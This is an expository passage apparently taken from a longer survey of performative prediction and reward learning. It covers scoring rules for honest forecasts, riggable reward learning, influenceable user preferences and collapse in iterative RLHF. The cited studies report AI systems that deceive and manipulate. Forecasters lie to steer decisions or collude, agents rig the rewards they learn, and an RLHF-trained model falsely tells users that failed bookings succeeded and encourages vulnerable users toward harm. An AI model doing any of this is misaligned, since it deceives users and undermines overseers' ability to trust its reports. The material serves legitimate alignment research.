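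No theorem in the paper covers a chain of runs. If every run satisfied the assumptions, the risks would at most add up, so ten runs with a bound of 0.1% each would have a total risk of at most 1%. But one of those assumptions is that nobody has shaped the data to steer the next predictor towards harm. If one run produced a dangerous predictor, its influence on the data could violate that assumption for every later run.

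Training successors only on cases where nobody read the forecast would remove each forecast's direct effect on its own outcome, but not the effects of earlier forecasts on other cases. Depositors may still remember last year's warnings even if nobody reads this year's forecast, and a bank that failed after one of those warnings will be missing from the new records.

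## Can conditional questions or competition keep advice honest?

A decision-maker can ask for a conditional forecast, which gives one probability for each available action. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, as in the example of the two traffic routes, the true probabilities don't depend on what the forecaster says. Boeken and colleagues call this property forecast-invariance.

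In their outbreak example, no single probability is correct, because any forecast above 50% triggers distancing that always works. But a forecaster can correctly say that the probability of an outbreak is 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Policy makers who read this impose distancing, no outbreak follows, and both statements remain true. A counterfactual oracle would give only the first number, leaving policy makers to work out what distancing would achieve.

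### When the action carries the whole effect

Boeken and colleagues state the condition for this using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The action must d-separate the forecast from the outcome, meaning no open path connects the two once the action is fixed.

A path from the forecast to the outcome stays open if the forecast affects the outcome other than through the decision to operate. A patient who hears a grim forecast may stop taking her medicine, whether or not the surgeon operates. The forecaster then has to condition on both the operation and the medicine. A hidden common cause of the decision and the outcome can also open a path. Suppose surgeons ignore a grim forecast only when the patient looks unusually fit. Survival among the patients they operate on then depends on the forecast, because the forecast determines how fit a patient had to look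 to get the operation.

The condition is also necessary when only the graph is known. Boeken and colleagues proved that whenever the forecast can affect the outcome through a path that bypasses the action, some causal model that fits the graph has no correct conditional forecast. In such a model, the outcome could contradict whatever the forecaster announced.

Conditional forecasts also make retraining simpler. If forecast-invariance holds, people take every action at least occasionally, and the model can represent the truth, then one round of retraining on enough data gives correct forecasts, and further rounds don't change them. The outbreak example fails the second condition. Policy makers who trusted the correct forecast would always impose distancing, so there would be no new data on what happens without it.

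Conditional questions work best when one person controls the action. In the bank-run example, thousands of depositors each decide whether to withdraw. A forecaster could say how likely the bank is to fail if a given share of them withdraw, but each depositor most wants to know how many others will.

### Advice that changes the decision

Even when an honest conditional forecast exists, it may not be the forecaster's best answer. The decision maker takes only one action, so nobody can check the forecasts for the other actions. Hudson gives an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. In it, a manager wants to run the project most likely to succeed. Project A has a 50% chance of success and Project B has a 25% chance. An expert knows both numbers and receives the logarithmic score of the forecast for whichever project the manager runs.

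If the expert is honest, the manager runs A, and the expert's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.693. If the expert instead gives A a 20% chance, the manager runs B. The forecast for B is honest, and its expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562

The expert gains 0.131 by getting the manager to run the worse project, and nobody ever finds out that the forecast for A was false.

Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem is general. If the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule for a single expert guarantees both the best action and a strict incentive to forecast its outcome honestly. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which the decision maker prefers, so the expert prefers a predictable failure to an uncertain success. Boeken and colleagues' impossibility theorem relied on a contrived reaction to the forecast,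 but here the decision maker reacts in the most sensible way.

In Hudson's medical example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The plain forecast with the lowest expected squared error is exactly 70%, which is not above the threshold, so the unit withholds extra care and 90% of these patients die. If the unit asks for conditional forecasts instead, the best-scoring answer is 90% without extra care and some higher number with it. The unit again withholds the care, and the forecaster scores well because outcomes are easier to predict when the risk of death is 90% than when it is 20%.

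### Taking every action some of the time

The manager could sometimes run the project with the worse forecast, so that either forecast might be tested, but this alone does not keep the expert honest. If 90% of the time the manager runs the project that looks better, and 10% of the time the other one, an honest expert's expected score is −0.680. An expert who gives A a 20% chance does better, with an expected score of −0.598.

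Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, solve this by dividing the score by the probability of the action taken. If d is the probability with which the manager runs a project, the expert receives

(score of the forecast for that project) / d

when the manager runs it. In the expected score, d cancels, leaving the sum of the expected scores for the two projects. An honest expert expects −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255, whichever project the manager favours. An expert who gives A a 20% chance expects −0.916 − 0.562 = −1.479. The forecast still affects the manager's choice, but the expert no longer gains from that.

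Chen and colleagues developed the method for decision markets, in which experts take turns revising the forecasts and each is paid for improving on the previous one. The incentive to lie can be even stronger there. Suppose a manager is choosing between two developers, and the market gives the first a 60% chance of finishing on time and the second 80%. An expert who believes the true chances are 70% and 80% can improve only the first forecast. If the expert reports these beliefs, the manager hires the second developer and the expert earns nothing. The expert can earn money by raising the first forecast to 70% and lowering the second below that, so that the manager hires the first developer.

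The repair works only if every action has some chance of being taken, however bad it looks. Chen and colleagues proved that no scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about an action that the decision maker will certainly not take, because no outcome will be observed to test that forecast. Making bad actions rarer increases the possible payments. If the manager runs B only 1% of the time and it succeeds, an expert who honestly gave it a 25% chance scores −139. A fixed budget therefore limits how small the manager can make the probabilities. If the unweighted payment could reach $100 and the budget is $1,000, each developer must have at least a 10% chance of being hired.

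Chen and colleagues concede that the promise to randomise is hard to believe, because a manager who knows which developer is faster will want to hire that one. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their actions, and that an AI system would need enormous amounts of training data to learn from very rare actions. The method better suits a program that makes many small decisions. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated agents that learned from scores of this type to forecast the results of actions whose value depended on the circumstances. Each agent held part of the relevant information.

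### Paying the expert by results

The decision maker could instead give the expert a share in the outcome. An expert who receives a fixed fraction of a project's profit wants the most profitable project to go ahead. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) worked out what else the decision maker can learn from an expert paid this way.

Suppose that the expert recommends a project and reports its expected value as m, and that the project then turns out to be worth y. One suitable payment is

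my − m²/2

If the true expected value is v, the expected payment for reporting m is mv − m²/2. This is highest at m = v, where it equals v²/2. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expert expects 0.125 for recommending A and reporting 0.5, but only 0.031 for recommending B and reporting 0.25. This is equivalent to letting the expert buy shares in the project at a rising price. The expert buys until the next share costs more than it is worth, so the number bought reveals the project's expected value.

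Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a single expert can't be strictly rewarded for revealing anything more about the outcome without spoiling the recommendation. Suppose Project C is certain to yield 0.49 and Project D is equally likely to yield 0 or 1, so D is slightly better on average. The expert receives the yield plus a bonus of up to 0.2 for an accurate forecast, based on a quadratic score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The expert then expects 0.49 + 0.2 = 0.69 from C and 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 from D, and so recommends C. A smaller bonus can also lead the expert to recommend the worse project if the two are closer in value.

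Boeken and colleagues point out that the bonus is safe if the decision maker knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than the largest possible bonus. This assumption might be reasonable for a choice between a risky operation and no operation, but not when there are many similar options.

The larger drawback is that somebody has to measure how good the outcome is. Hudson considers this a serious weakness for AI systems, since it is very hard to specify everything that people value. The decision maker can rate the one outcome that occurs instead of writing down her values in advance. But an outcome can change her values or her ability to report them, and an expert whose payment depends on her rating would profit from an outcome that made her rate it too highly.

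A decision maker with two experts can pay one a share of the results for recommending an action, then pay the other by a proper score for forecasting what that action will lead to. The second expert can't affect the choice, so the decision maker gets a full forecast as well as a good recommendation, even if the two experts know different things. She still has to rate the result. She must also keep experts from selling shares short, as Oesterheld and Conitzer warn, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice.

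### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing the expert only for the divergence, the part of the expected score that measures inaccuracy. An honest forecast then has an expected penalty of zero, however hard the event is to predict.

The decision maker doesn't know the true distribution, but she can estimate the divergence if the same forecast applies to several cases. Suppose that the forecast for an action is f, and that the event happens in a fraction r of the n cases in which people take that action. For squared error, the penalty is

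(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

Even a perfect forecast will usually differ from r by chance, and the second term corrects for this. This correction works with as few as two cases. If the forecast is 50%, the penalty is 0.25 when both cases turn out the same way and −0.25 when they differ. If the true probability is also 50%, these results are equally likely and average to zero. If the true probability is 25%, the average is 0.0625, which is the square of the forecast's error.

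The manager's expert would no longer gain by persuading the manager to switch from project A to project B, because an honest forecast for either one has an expected penalty of zero. The method also works for plain forecasts. If the newspaper could publish the same forecast about many similar banks, a forecast of 100% would have an expected penalty of about 0.003, while forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would have none. The forecaster would have no reason to exaggerate or to prefer the forecast that keeps most of the banks open.

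The same indifference limits the method's usefulness to a manager. An expert who falsely gives A a 20% chance and is honest about B still has an expected penalty of zero, so the expert neither gains nor loses by lying. If the decision maker takes each action at least some of the time, honesty about all of them becomes the only way to avoid a penalty. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this one doesn't require her to know the probabilities with which she acts. But it does require at least two comparable cases for each action, so it can't score advice about one-off decisions such as a merger or a war.

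### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's solution needs neither repeated cases nor a measure of the decision maker's values. At least two forecasters give conditional forecasts, and each receives its own score minus the average score of its rivals. With n forecasters, forecaster i receives

S_i = s_i − (sum of the other forecasters' scores)/(n − 1)

where s_i is a symmetric, strictly proper score for i's forecast of the action taken. These payments always add up to zero. If an action makes the outcome easier to predict, everyone's score rises and the differences between them need not change. A forecaster who knows no more than its rivals therefore can't profit just by moving the decision maker to an easier case.

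The decision maker also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In the main version, she believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. Suppose that one forecaster honestly gives Projects A and B chances of 50% and 25%. Under the logarithmic score, the other forecaster can expect:

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Project the manager runs | Expected payment |
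|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 0 |
| 20% | 25% | A | −0.223 |
| 50% | 60% | B | −0.253 |

Understating A's prospects no longer works, because the manager believes the honest forecaster. Overstating B's prospects does change the decision, but the false forecast is then tested.

The general proof that this works assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. A forecaster can then always avoid an expected loss by being honest, since no rival can expect a higher score on the same action. In equilibrium, no forecaster can do better by changing only its own forecasts, so each one's expected payment is at least zero. Because the payments add up to zero, every expected payment must be exactly zero.

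Suppose a forecaster makes an action look better than the best action really is. The decision maker then takes an overrated action, and another forecaster can earn a positive amount by forecasting that action honestly, without changing the decision maker's choice. If a forecaster instead understates the best action, a rival can forecast it honestly, the decision maker takes it, and the rival again earns a positive amount. Neither situation can be an equilibrium, so in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and every forecaster is honest about it.

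A decision maker who doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecasts can average them instead. With two forecasters, this works if her preferences follow the usual rules of expected utility. With three or more, they might all understate how good the best action is, and one forecaster who reported honestly instead might not raise the average enough for her to choose it. Hudson proved that averaging still works if groups of forecasters can change their reports together, because the others can then jointly profit from exposing anyone whose lie would block the best action.

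Hudson also proved that any symmetric scoring rule that gives these guarantees must have the zero-sum form above, apart from an added amount that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Honest incentives of this kind are therefore unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in deliberately. The theorem doesn't rule out the other repairs, since payment by results is not symmetric, randomising means not always taking the best action, and the divergence penalty requires several observations.

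None of this removes the forecast's influence unless the decision maker describes the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a diner who asks only which restaurant to choose leaves the forecaster free to influence what she orders there. Detailed descriptions produce a very long list of actions, but the decision maker can split the list in half, ask which half leads to a better result, and repeat. About ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 actions, and Hudson proved that the forecasters still have no reason to lie during this process.

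### A test with small neural networks

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated user chose actions at random, but was more likely to choose those with higher expected utility according to the forecasts. The training gradient included each forecast's effect on the user's choice, so that a forecaster could learn to steer that choice.

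Without competition, the forecaster became the most accurate of all on the actions the user took. Its accuracy over all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's utility stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself because the worse the forecast for an action was, the more the forecaster gained by discouraging the user from taking it. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and the user's utility kept improving.

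In one version, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. Let D_a be the probability that the user takes action a, s_a the model's score on it, and r_a the copy's score. The expected payment is the sum of D_a(s_a − r_a) over all actions, and its gradient is

sum of D_a ∇s_a + sum of (s_a − r_a) ∇D_a

The second sum, the steering term, is zero because the two scores are equal. This version therefore trains the model in almost the same way as ordinary supervised training, which already ignores the forecast's influence.

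In the other version, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts from the same model. When the forecaster had already learned to steer, this reduced the steering faster and further than removing the influence from the gradient did, and it left the user better off. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster gains if the user takes the action the two forecasts disagree about, and taking that action tests a forecast that might otherwise have stayed wrong.

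Hudson got similar results when averaging the forecasts, using squared error or adding more competitors. These experiments show that the incentives work on small networks trained by gradient descent, but they don't show whether the incentives would work on a capable model that runs its own search for the best-scoring answer.

### Collusion, ignorance and untested forecasts

Two forecasters can't both increase their payments by colluding, because one's gain is the other's loss, but they might still collude if they care about something else. If both give A a 20% chance and B a 25% chance, the manager runs B and each expects a payment of zero, the same as if both were honest. Either could earn 0.223 by telling the truth about A, so the agreement is stable only if each values running B more than that payment. Two copies of one model may be especially likely to tell the same lie, in which case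 neither would expose the other. Training against a frozen copy would still push the model towards the truth about A if the manager sometimes ran A, but only while training continued.

Unequal knowledge can make lying profitable even for a forecaster that cares only about its payment. Suppose one forecaster knows both probabilities, while its rival is right about A but believes B has only a 5% chance. If the better-informed forecaster claims B has a 51% chance, the manager runs B. The forecaster then beats its rival by 0.084 on average, because the payment rule penalizes a forecast of 51% less than one of 5%. It would have earned nothing by being honest. The manager ends up with the worse project and a false forecast, much like the manager hiring a developer in Chen and colleagues' example. Hudson names unequal information as the main open problem in the theory. The experiments found no dishonesty,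 even when forecasters disagreed slightly, but they did not include a forecaster that knew much more than its rival.

When both forecasters know the truth, the same manoeuvre discourages extreme lies about actions that nobody takes. If one of them gave B a chance below about 8%, the other could gain by raising its own forecast for B to just over 50%. But the manoeuvre doesn't deter any forecast for B between about 8% and 50%, although the true chance is 25%. A manager who only wants to choose the right project can tolerate this inaccuracy. It would be a serious flaw if developers used the forecasts to train another AI system, because the forecasts for untaken actions would also shape what that system learned to do.

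The decision maker could make honesty strictly best for every action by choosing an action on which the forecasters disagree whenever there is one. But real forecasters make small errors, so they would disagree about every action, and her choices would have little to do with what she wanted. Hudson suggests a more practical method, in which she randomises only among actions she would be willing to take if she knew the truth. Under some conditions on how she randomises, competing forecasters then have a strict incentive to be honest about all of those actions. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' method, she never has to risk a disastrous action to get honest forecasts about the acceptable ones.

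## Can an agent be kept from steering the reward it learns?

The forecasters described so far could influence events but not the rule that scored them, whereas an agent that learns its reward function from people while it acts can influence both. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever career the parent names. Success is easier in banking, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child gets the most reward by asking the mother. The child already knows her answer, so the child learns nothing by asking and only selects the reward function that gives more.

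### Riggable and influenceable learning

Let a history h be the full record of what an agent did and observed. A reward-learning process assigns each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h) after that history. An agent that learns its reward and maximises it at the same time looks for the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = sum over h of P(h | π) × [sum over R of P(R | h) R(h)]

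The history matters twice here. It determines how well the agent does by each reward function, and it determines which reward function counts.

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that limit the agent's control over which one counts. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by P(R | h). The process is unriggable if, from any point h′ in the history,

sum over h of P(h | h′, π) e(h) is the same for every policy π

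The agent may still learn something, but it can't push the expected result in any direction.

The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. This requires fixed probabilities P(R | μ) that link each possible environment μ to reward functions, such that for every history

P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

When a reward-learning process is uninfluenceable, the agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function is right for that environment. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because a Bayesian learner's average future belief is the same whatever evidence it chooses to gather.

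Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

If a separate coin toss decides each parent's answer, the chance of hearing "banker" is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks. But in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother would make banking certainly right and asking the father would make it certainly wrong, so no fixed probability P(R | μ) fits both.

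An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's reward function rewards a win by its own side. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that swaps the reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still press the switch, because it will then be rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is easy.

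Riggable processes can lead to something worse. Suppose the child knows what each parent will say, and asking the mother costs 1 under both reward functions:

| Child asks | By the banker's reward | By the doctor's reward | Reward function the child adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's |

Asking the father is better by either standard, but the child still asks the mother because that earns 9 by the banker's standard, while asking the father earns only 1 by the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of reward under every candidate reward function. For any riggable process, one can replace the reward functions, without changing the structure of the process, so that the best policy does accept such a loss.

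### Learning what people would have said

The repair that Armstrong and colleagues propose works for any learning process. The designers choose a default policy π₀ in advance, and the agent uses the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had followed π₀:

P(R | μ) = sum over h of P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

An agent that must maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If it must instead maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own achieves nothing. That reward function depends only on the environment, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. Counterfactual oracles rely on the same idea.

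Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair in a small grid world. The agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move costs 0.1. The father is nearer than the mother, but the default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner, by its own count | Ordinary learner, by the correct reward | Counterfactual learner |
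|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, while the counterfactual learner goes straight to the money. In the second, the ordinary learner asks nobody, because while it stays undecided it can credit itself with half the value of the money, which it would lose on hearing "doctor". In the third, the ordinary learner asks the father because he is closer, and gets the wrong answer whenever the parents disagree.

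The designers decided that the mother is right when they chose the default policy; the repair doesn't establish it. They also need to define what counts as asking a parent, and the agent needs to know what would have happened under a policy it isn't following. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Making the process uninfluenceable therefore gives up some of the freedom to correct mistakes later, which is a main reason to learn rewards from people.

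### When the preferences themselves change

The child's parents have fixed opinions, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that can change what people want. It models each person as having a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates the agent's actions, including beliefs and moods. The same action can then get different rewards at different times, so somebody has to decide which evaluation counts.

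In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would initially rate this at −100, but once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. If the system maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step, it will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. If it judges every step by Bob's initial ratings, it won't show him the theories. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him, and will convert him back if he recovers.

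An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it without encouragement. If an assistant serves this ambition, he becomes a poet and hates it, with a reward of −10 per step. The assistant will keep him writing poetry because he initially wanted to be a poet.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a flaw in each:

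| Whose evaluation counts | What the objective removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The authority of outdated wishes | A reason to make people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Hasty judgements | A reason to win final approval by any means |
| The person at the start | The gain from creating a more generous judge | Lock-in, and harm by later standards, as with Derek |
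| The person as they would have been without the AI | Lock-in to the starting preferences | Influence that this uninfluenced person would favour, as with Derek |
| The person at each moment, with preferences required to develop as they would have without the AI | All influence on preferences | Often nothing but inaction |
| The person now, with the future ignored | Plans that pay off later | Influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
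| One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Conflict between versions | The choice itself, and influence that serves the chosen version |
| Every possible version, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Influence that some version would reject | Often nothing but inaction |

A short planning horizon is only a partial remedy. It prevents manipulation that takes many steps, but it can encourage manipulation whose harms come later. For example, clickbait raises a user's interest at first but later lowers their trust, so a recommender that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

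Some influence is good, since a therapy chatbot would be useless if it never changed how its users think. Nothing in the mathematics distinguishes good influence from bad, as Carroll and colleagues show by retelling Bob's story so that the same numbers describe a change that seems desirable. The last objective in the table avoids this judgement by allowing only influence that every version of the person accepts, but in Bob's case only inaction meets that condition.

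### Leaving out the path through a person's preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive without saying which preferences are good. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political views, delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. In a causal diagram, an agent has an incentive to control the delicate part Z if a chain of arrows runs from its action through Z to its reward.

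Let U(a, z) be the total reward when the agent takes action a and Z takes the value z. Let Z_a be the value that Z takes after action a, and ā a default action. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of U(a, Z_a), while a path-specific agent maximises the expected value of

U(a, Z_ā)

The path-specific agent gets credit for everything its action achieves except through changes to Z. Its objective has the same form as the decoupled risk in performative prediction, which scores one model on the data that another induces. The steering term through Z is zero because the default stays fixed.

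Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way.

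If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way. It doesn't use the person's position as a means, but it doesn't protect it either. An agent rewarded for keeping the person on the path would have a reason to stop anyone from moving, including the person. Likewise, a recommender rewarded for keeping a user's tastes constant would gain by hiding a review that might change them, while one with no incentive to control those tastes would not. If the second recommender updated its default to the user's current state, it would follow the user to the new taste.

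In Carroll and colleagues' terms, locking in Bob's beliefs and requiring that preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI both create an incentive to preserve. Indifference avoids that incentive but doesn't protect against side effects. Derek's assistant could be entirely indifferent to his preferences and still ruin his life by helping him become a poet.

Indifference is therefore enough only if Z is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at Z are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues tested their path-specific objective in Krueger and colleagues' news recommender simulation, where users always become more interested in what they see. The objective slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed each user the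 same topics more often.

The designers also have to estimate how Z would have developed under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how Z normally changes, or freezing Z at its current value. Except for effects within a single step, experiments alone can't determine the quantity the agent should maximise, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

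### Retraining the reward model on the policy's own answers

Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to assign each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y to y′ is

1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])

The developers then train the language model, or policy, to produce answers with high scores. In the iterative version, they collect new comparisons of the updated policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them, and repeat. The policy thus generates the data that determine its future reward. The process is riggable whenever the average result of training the reward model depends on the policy.

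To keep the policy from wandering into answers that the reward model can't judge, developers subtract a penalty:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, π_ref. For a given reward model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β)

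Suppose that 20% of the reference model's answers are flattering, that flattery scores 0.6 more than plain answers, and that β = 0.2. The odds of flattery then rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its share rises to 83%. If the developers keep the original reference model and the scores stay the same, another round of training leaves the share at 83%. If they instead use the latest policy as the reference, the odds rise by another factor of 20 and the share reaches 99%. Updating the reference this way limits only how far the policy can shift in each round. A fixed reference limits the total shift for a given set of scores, but it allows a larger shift if retraining widens the gap in scores.

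Neither kind of reference for the KL penalty removes the incentive to steer the reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that the steering term is the same with both.

### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues treat the policy as the leader in a Stackelberg game and the reward model as the follower. Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ*(θ) the parameters that the reward model reaches when trained on the policy's answers, and J the policy's objective. The full gradient is

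∇_θ J + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_φ J

Standard training follows only the ordinary term, ∇_θ J, and leaves out the steering term, which comes from the policy's effect on the reward model.

Gauthier and colleagues prove that following the full gradient is equivalent to ordinary training on a different reward:

r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

The vector I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters per unit of extra weight on that answer in its training data. The vector g is the direction of parameter change that raises the average score of the policy's answers fastest. An answer therefore gets a bonus if training the reward model on it would raise that average score, and a penalty if it would lower it.

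The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model. If the reward model learns by squared error from the true value U of each answer, a rough approximation is

−(r − U) s

where s is the squared length of the gradient of r with respect to the reward model's parameters. This lowers the reward of overrated answers and raises that of underrated ones. The proposed method, foresighted policy optimisation, adds this correction to the policy's reward with an adjustable weight.

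Without the correction, the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. In a simulation where an answer was a list of ten numbers and one list was ideal, standard training first approached the ideal and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, and a larger reward model greatly improved standard training.

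They also tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. A frozen copy of the model supplied preferences in place of human judgement. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. One version of the correction queried the frozen copy about the candidate answers. The other, called lookahead, estimated the reward model's errors from the change in its scores between its last two updates. A different model then compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions.

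| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the judge vs standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction vs standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The larger gain is hard to interpret because the winning version also had more information when it chose among answers. Standard training used the judge only to retrain the reward model. The lookahead comparison is fairer, but the advantage it shows is small (one-sided p = 0.029).

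### Accurate labels that teach the wrong lesson

A policy can also distort its reward model even when every label is accurate. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B to link the quality of its answers to an irrelevant word. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't, about equally often. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a training pair.

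In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. With human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. The judge, GPT-4.1, did not favor the word itself. Given two answers with similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But a comparison records only which answer is better, not why, so the reward model also learned to score answers higher for using the word. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to 100%, even though the standard objective includes a KL penalty for departing from the initial model. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers, without further training, raised the share from 20% to 60%.

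The method also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of brands such as Tesla, and an interest in self-preservation. Separately trained reward models that penalized the word "AI" didn't prevent the amplification, because they still gave the better answers higher scores. When good and poor answers were equally likely to contain the word, it did not become more common.

By the fifth round, iterative retraining had greatly slowed both the growth of the bias and the improvement in answer quality. The best policy from each round mentioned "AI" almost every time, so most of the new comparisons were between two biased answers and no longer favoured the word.

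Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the model, and it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. The effect didn't require the model to have any information about its training. A small amount of skewed data can be enough, since the bias grew about as much when only 5% of the comparisons paired a good biased answer with a poor unbiased one.

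### Users who reward manipulation

Labels can also go wrong, because an answer can change the judgement of the person who rates it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model's original safety training had made it almost entirely well behaved in most of the test situations.

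Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to please users. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, which they couldn't check. When users considered doing something dangerous, it left out the risks, because those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and gave higher ratings. It also encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. The conversations had only one or two exchanges, so none of this required long-term planning.

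A model can learn to manipulate users even when only a few are susceptible. In one test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions no longer said that these users were gullible. Paid annotators are harder to target this way because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answers.

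The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the behaviour, even at 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change, including in the test with 2%.

The users in these experiments were language models given instructions, so the results don't show how often real people reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less because an agent can learn to target the users who reward it, even if they are a small minority.

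### Should training restore the steering term or remove it?

Gauthier et al. restore the steering term to improve alignment, while Armstrong et al. and Farquhar et al. remove it to prevent manipulation. The disagreement is largely about the labels. In the formula −(r − U) s, the correction penalizes an overrated answer on the assumption that retraining will reveal its true value, but retraining reveals only the label, which may differ from the true value.

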